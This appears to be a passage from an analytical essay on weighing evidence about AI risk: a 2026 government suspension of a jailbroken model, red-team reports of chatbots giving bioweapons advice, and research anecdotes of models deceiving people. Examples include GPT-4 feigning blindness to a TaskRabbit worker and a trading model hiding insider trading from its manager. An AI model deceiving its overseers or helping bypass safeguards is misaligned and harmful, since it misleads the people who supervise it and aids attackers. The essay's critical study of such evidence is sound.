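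Anthropic doesn't dispute what Fable 5 produced, so Amazon's motives matter only to how seriously officials should have taken Jassy's opinion of it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and could invest $20 billion more. It also hosts Anthropic's models and competes with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Amazon therefore has a reason to play down a flaw as an investor and to exaggerate one as a competitor.

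### The case for acting first

The best argument for the government starts from what officials knew on 12 June. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had said Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards. Outsiders had found a way past some of those safeguards within about two days of the release. Anthropic said the technique was simple, and a simple technique is easy for others to discover and repeat. Anthropic also said that hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

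Officials who couldn't yet tell how much the bypass unlocked had a reason to suspend the model first and investigate afterwards. If the bypass did unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, attackers could have used them at once, and a theft of data or an attack on a hospital can't be undone, while a suspension can be lifted the next day.

This argument is strong for the first few days and gets weaker after that. Suppose officials put the odds of serious danger at 1 to 4 and think anything above 1 to 10 justifies a suspension, so they suspend the model. Suppose a retest over the weekend then gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the bypass is harmless as if it is dangerous. That lowers the odds to 1 to 80, and officials should end the suspension then, whereas the actual suspension lasted 18 days.

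A needless suspension can also reduce security. The open letter argued that taking the best models away from defenders was dangerous while foreign models were improving quickly. If Fable 5 would have helped companies repair more flaws than it helped criminals exploit, each extra day of the suspension made attacks slightly easier.

The government also had an option between doing nothing and shutting the model down. Anthropic's filters could already send suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so the company could have sent all security-related coding requests there until it understood the bypass, and users would have kept the rest of the model. But both sides would have had to agree quickly on which requests were risky, and by all accounts they didn't trust each other enough that Friday to agree on much. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened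 if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model, and that if the government recalled every company's models on that basis, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts agree. This supports Anthropic's argument, because if every model has narrow jailbreaks, finding one doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

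Press accounts suggest that officials at one stage demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. The government didn't ultimately hold Fable 5 to this standard, which Anthropic had objected to. It accepted a filter that, by Anthropic's figures, fails to stop a small share of attempts using a technique it was trained to block.

The objection has limits. Officials told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because those models were less capable than Mythos. By that standard, a narrow jailbreak would justify withdrawing only the most capable models, and most releases could continue. Later that month the White House did ask OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, which Gold attributed to the model's advanced capabilities.

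If Fable 5 is safe only because of its safeguards, and every safeguard can fail, one could conclude that the standard is too strict, but one could also conclude that companies shouldn't release models with such abilities to the public. Anthropic answers that it doesn't rely on any one safeguard. It tries to ensure that jailbreaks either are narrow or take a lot of resources to find, monitors use, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. That answer is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often the monitoring catches an attacker in time, and Anthropic's statement gives no figure for this.

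The objection also doesn't settle whether this bypass was harmless. A company could be right that narrow jailbreaks generally don't justify a recall and still misjudge how severe a specific one is. Anthropic had a lot of revenue at stake, so its judgment needed an outside check. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

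### The comparison that would have settled it

Anthropic's main evidence was that weaker models could find the same flaws. This shows that the output in Amazon's report was not dangerous, but it doesn't show how much the technique could have obtained. The flaws were so simple that a model with the abilities of either Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 would find them, so the result is about equally likely whether the bypass unlocked a little or a lot.

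Testers could have found out by using harder tasks. They would choose hacking tasks that Mythos 5 usually solves and Opus 4.8 usually doesn't, then try them on Fable 5 with Amazon's technique. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 60% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 10%. With only ten independent tasks, the evidence would be:

| Tasks that Fable 5 solves with the bypass | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Ability like Opus 4.8's, by 246 to 1 |
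| 3 of 10 | Ability like Opus 4.8's, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 4 of 10 | Ability like Mythos 5's, by 10 to 1 |
| 6 of 10 | Ability like Mythos 5's, by 1,820 to 1 |

One success in ten tasks would have made the government's position very hard to defend, and six would have made Anthropic's just as hard to defend. Three or four would suggest that the bypass unlocked some of the extra ability but not all of it, and the testers would need to run more tasks. They would also have to record how many tries each task took and how much skill the tester needed.

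Anthropic had all three models and could probably have run a small version of this test within a day. Government testers could have repeated it, so nobody would have had to take the company's word. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the evidence it has published is the comparison on the flaws from Amazon's report. Both sides argued about whether the jailbreak was "narrow" or "serious", although they could have measured how much it added.

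Officials might have worried less about Amazon's technique than about what somebody would find next, since outsiders had found the first one so quickly. This test wouldn't have addressed that worry, because measuring how easily people can find new attacks requires trying to find them.

### Known and unknown techniques

The 99% figure is almost no evidence of how well the filter would block new attacks, because Anthropic trained the filter to recognize the technique in Amazon's report and then measured how often it blocked that same technique.

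Developers can better estimate how well a filter will block new attacks by leaving some known techniques out of its training. With ten known kinds of bypass, they would train the filter on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each kind had been left out once. If the filter blocked 99% of attacks of the kinds it had trained on but only 60% of attacks of the kinds left out, 60% would be the better estimate. Even that would probably be too optimistic, because a real attacker can study the filter's responses and change her approach.

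The figure does show that Anthropic could repair a specific weakness in under three weeks, but the repair may have made little difference to anyone using Amazon's technique. When the new filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, the user gets much the same help. Anthropic's main argument against the suspension depends on the bypass having been harmless. If it was, the new filter added almost no security while blocking more harmless requests. The filter was worth having if the bypass was harmful, but then Anthropic's argument fails.

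The filter's side effects may have been temporary. Anthropic reported in September that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch. It also reported finding no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Fable 5.1 is a different model with updated filters, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well the June filter would have blocked new techniques.

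Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, quote a letter in which Lutnick reserves the government's right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments. In the quoted passage, he doesn't specify what kind of jailbreak would count as such a change. A severity scale like the one Anthropic is drafting could supply a threshold, if the government and the companies agreed beforehand which level justifies a patch and which a withdrawal.

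## Why demonstrations get too much or too little weight

In the dispute over Fable 5, officials believed Anthropic was dismissing the serious danger of a single bypass, while Anthropic's supporters believed the bypass was trivial and the government had overreacted. Psychologists have studied both kinds of error since the 1970s, often by giving people lists of names or small gambles. None of the classic experiments described here tested people who make decisions about AI, so applying their results to AI policy is an extrapolation.

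### Vivid cases and frightening outcomes

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named this habit "availability" in a 1973 paper. They played people a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Listeners asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Of 99 people asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

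A transcript of a chatbot planning an attack is easy to recall, like a famous name. The New York Times opened its April account with Relman going cold at his laptop one evening. Readers will remember that scene much longer than a success rate, and they never hear about most of the conversations in which a chatbot refused.

Fear can also make people less sensitive to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

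| Outcome to avoid | If its chance is 1% | If its chance is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

In one experiment, people would pay eighteen times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one, but less than one and a half times as much when the threat was an electric shock. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this weak response to probability "probability neglect". Fear may not fully explain it, since McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) argued that people find it hard to combine a probability with anything that isn't already a number.

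Taking a small chance of a catastrophe seriously is not probability neglect. In the earlier invented example, a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out a biological attack mattered a great deal if the attack could kill a million people. Probability neglect would be reacting just as strongly to a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who wants a model withdrawn should be able to name a probability low enough to change their mind.

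People also trust small samples too much. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment on 20 people that had produced a statistically significant result. They asked 84 research psychologists, who used statistics in their work, how likely a repeat with ten people was to be significant too. The median answer was 85%, but the correct answer is a little under 50%. Only 9 of them answered between 40% and 60%.

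Judging a model from a few trials can make it look either too dangerous or too safe. If a jailbreak works on three questions out of three, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 29% to 100%, so it may be much less reliable than it looks. Three refusals out of three are equally weak evidence that a safeguard works, because the 95% interval for the attack's success rate then runs from 0% to 71%.

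Stories are more persuasive than statistics only in some cases. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) pooled the results of dozens of earlier studies and found that stories were more persuasive when the issue involved a severe threat, concerned people's health or affected them personally, while statistics were more persuasive when people had little emotional involvement. We should therefore expect a transcript about a biological weapon to move the public more than a success rate would, while a story about a flaw in accounting software might not. It is less clear whether the transcript would also have more influence than the success rate on an official who spends weeks on the evidence with technical advisers.

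### When nothing has happened yet

People can also give rare events too little weight, especially when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In one of their problems, people chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points.

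Some participants read a description of these odds. Others had to work them out by clicking two buttons, with each click showing one possible outcome, before making a single real choice. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled outcomes.

Many of the samplers had probably never seen the large loss. The median participant clicked about 15 times, and someone who clicked the risky button seven times had a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that such unlucky samples explain most of the difference, so the participants may have reasoned sensibly from what they saw.

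A developer's staff could be in the same position. Suppose a company's models have a 1% chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe, or about 11% a year. The staff would have a 79% chance of seeing two years pass without one. If they knew only that 24 months had passed safely, the 95% interval for the monthly risk would still reach 14%.

Even that calculation assumes the risk stays constant, but the models change every few months. Two years without an incident involving weaker models are poor evidence about the risk from a new model that can break into a simulated company network.

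This may help explain why newspaper readers and engineers disagree about the same demonstration, even if neither group is careless or hysterical. The readers have a description of a rare event, while the engineers have months of experience in which it didn't happen. But Hertwig and colleagues studied small gambles with clear outcomes, and an engineer also knows things about the model that participants couldn't learn by clicking a button.

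### Patched, expert, already public

Developers often respond to a demonstration by saying they have patched the flaw, the tester was an expert, or the information is on the internet anyway, and each of these replies is sometimes right. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said the April conversations reflected public information, according to SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026).

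A patch is a good answer to a demonstrated attack if the developer controls every copy of the model, users can't switch back to an older version, and the fix also stops variations of the attack. Even then, the patched flaw is evidence about how many other flaws remain.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many bypasses remain undiscovered by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds eight bypasses, the other finds six, and two are on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's bypasses, so its eight are probably about a third of the total, which would be 24. Together the teams have found 12, so about 12 remain. If five had been on both lists, the estimated total would be just under ten, and the teams would already have found nine. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. For bypasses, the estimate will usually be too low because both teams tend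 to find the easy ones.

If the concern is what novices could do, the tester's expertise matters when the attack relied heavily on the expert's questions. It matters much less if a novice could copy the prompts, which testers can check by giving them to one. The tester's field also matters, because a jailbreak specialist may know no virology. His success would then prove that the safeguards can fail, but not that the answer is any good.

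The objection that the information is already on the internet holds if the same person could have found and assembled it in about the same time without the model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this objection for novices using mid-2025 models. Joe Torres, a co-author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The objection fails for the computer-based tasks in Zhang's study, where models helped novices a great deal.

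### Who gains from the result

In September 2026 the BBC reported on a case in which both sides had a commercial interest. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, had found in July that it could get past the safeguards of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The models then gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a summary of the BBC report by the news site bdnews24.

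Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published its findings on 12 September. According to Mindgard, Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment. Moonshot said it welcomed outside scrutiny and was reviewing the matter. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

Mindgard gains customers if AI models look dangerous, and Moonshot gains customers if its models look safe. Either company can give the public a distorted picture without lying by reporting only the results that help it, such as the attack that worked for Mindgard or the tests that went well for Moonshot. The published accounts don't include the number of attacks Mindgard tried or the refusal rate Moonshot considers high.

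A model can refuse almost all harmful requests made directly and still comply with many under attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of the research organization FAR.AI report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% of requests under attack. The refusal rate for direct requests helps estimate what happens when an unskilled person simply asks, but it does almost nothing to rebut a demonstrated jailbreak.

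Mindgard's evidence is uneven too. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said a jailbroken Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations" on other nefarious topics, which suggests that the jailbreak was broad. But the researchers did not establish whether the weapons advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers behind it and reach the internet. This claim about what might be possible deserves less weight than the answers Mindgard obtained.

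Patching would solve only part of the problem, because Kimi is an open-weight model and people have their own copies.

Readers can allow for incentives by asking how likely the same announcement would be if the model were safe. Suppose a security firm could find something alarming to publish about 90% of weakly protected models and 60% of well-protected ones. An alarming report would then be only 1.5 times as likely for a weakly protected model as for a well-protected one. A developer's reassuring statement is also weak evidence, because the developer would probably make it whether or not the model were safe. An admission that hurts the speaker, such as OpenAI's about the universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, is stronger evidence.

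Testers with nothing to sell can help readers judge such claims. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking ability of a related model, Kimi K3, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the results. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The evaluation is more informative than either company's statement because it measures Kimi K3's performance and compares it with that of other models. It doesn't confirm Mindgard's findings about biology, though, and the American government has its own interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

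Confidentiality agreements, like the one that keeps Relman from naming the chatbot he tested, make demonstrations harder to judge. There are good reasons to keep the details of a biological weapon secret, but these agreements also cover information that wouldn't help anyone build one, including the number of campaigns, the hours spent and the share of campaigns that failed. A developer could publish those figures and let a few independent specialists read the rest.

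Moonshot left two private emails unanswered but responded to a call from the BBC. That also gives the next security firm a reason to go to the press sooner and to make its findings sound as frightening as possible.

### Anecdotes about scheming

Researchers who study whether AI models deceive people have had a similar argument about the evidence for "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers didn't intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that too much of this evidence consists of striking examples. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which itself runs red-team tests.

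They compare these demonstrations to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and many people thought she had invented a new phrase. Her trainers had not counted how often she produced meaningless combinations. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it, and the field's funding collapsed.

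One of the best-known stories about AI deception has similar gaps. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to block bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

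Some researchers are careful about what they claim from an example. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn reported that a model managing a pretend stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. They called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was. But such caveats don't prevent others from citing the work as stronger evidence than it is. Summerfield and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred, under what circumstances, and how often it occurred in a suitable control condition.

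A good reply is that researchers have to find rare and serious behaviour before they can count it. Terrace could count Nim's signs because Nim produced them all day long, but if a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers may not know what to look for until somebody finds an example. Others can then design a test for it.

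Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes are useful for pointing out possible worst cases, but argue that one event doesn't reveal a tendency. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be a cheat or may just have made a mistake, and the only way to tell is to see whether it happens again. They also reject the idea that researchers should lower their standards of evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. This seems right, as long as the danger still affects the decision, because a possible catastrophe is a reason to act even when scheming is less likely, but not a reason to think scheming is more likely.

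This criticism applies less strongly to red-teaming for misuse. A researcher's hints may ruin a test of whether a model would deceive people by itself, just as a trainer's hints ruin a test of whether an ape can use language by itself. But a real attacker would give a model as many hints as possible, so the red-teamer's prompting is part of the attack. It is a problem only when someone wants to know how much the model contributed or whether a less skilled person could do the same.

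### When one case is conclusive

Doctors have long had to decide how much a single case proves. If a patient gets a headache after taking a new drug, the drug may have had nothing to do with it, since people often get headaches anyway. But Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes That Provide Definitive Evidence*, described four kinds of case in which one report can settle whether a drug or other treatment caused the harm. Each has a rough equivalent in red-teaming:

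| Conclusive medical case | Equivalent in a red-team test |
|---|---|
| The drug itself turns up in the body, for example as the material of a kidney stone | The answer is in the developer's logs, together with the model version and active safeguards |
| The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug | The answer contains a correct and necessary step that the tester's prompts didn't |
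| A physical or chemical test proves the damage | An independent expert confirms that the output works |
| An infection comes from the treatment or from contamination of it | Another tester gets the same kind of answer from the same version |

A red-team success that meets all four conditions leaves little doubt that the model gave help that works. Hacking cases can often meet them, because someone can run the code on an isolated computer. Biological cases usually fail the third condition, because making the organism to check the instructions would be dangerous. According to the published accounts, the weapons advice Mindgard obtained also fails the third condition.

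Even a conclusive medical case doesn't show how many patients the drug will harm, just as a fully verified jailbreak gives no success rate.

Uplift is how much a model's help adds to what someone could have done anyway. Even a complete record of the Gujarat physician's conversations wouldn't show what he could have found without them.

### How far experts moved

Forecasting surveys give more direct evidence of how people weigh results about AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The researchers then asked how the estimates would change in various hypothetical situations. The experts' median answers included:

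| Situation | Risk for the year |
|---|---|
| No further assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts would have multiplied their estimate by five because of a test score. Their median rose slightly more with the score than with a scenario in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus. This is odd, because the score is only an indirect sign of that ability. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the experts either gave the test too much weight or found it hard to put numbers on hypothetical events.

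Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If people had updated as the experts predicted, later estimates would have been much higher. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people for the laboratory trial, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey's definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

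This is a reason to be cautious about what people say they would believe after a future result. It doesn't prove that anyone failed to update their beliefs, because the two surveys had different groups of respondents and the big AI companies had strengthened their safeguards between the surveys.

Parry and colleagues also measured how opinions actually changed. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the respondents gave new estimates of the risk after learning that the trial had found no significant benefit from AI. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

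A small change was reasonable because the trial tested novices with mid-2025 models, while the survey also counted laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people as human-caused outbreaks. The respondents said that if a future trial found that novices had a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would only about double, to 0.7%.

The respondents may have trusted the trial more when they predicted the result of a repeat. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and the middle half of the forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. That is very close agreement, given that four of 77 people succeeded in the original trial. Respondents may have agreed partly because they saw one another's forecasts. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a repeat of the same size would have about a one-in-six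 chance of a result below 3% or above 11%.
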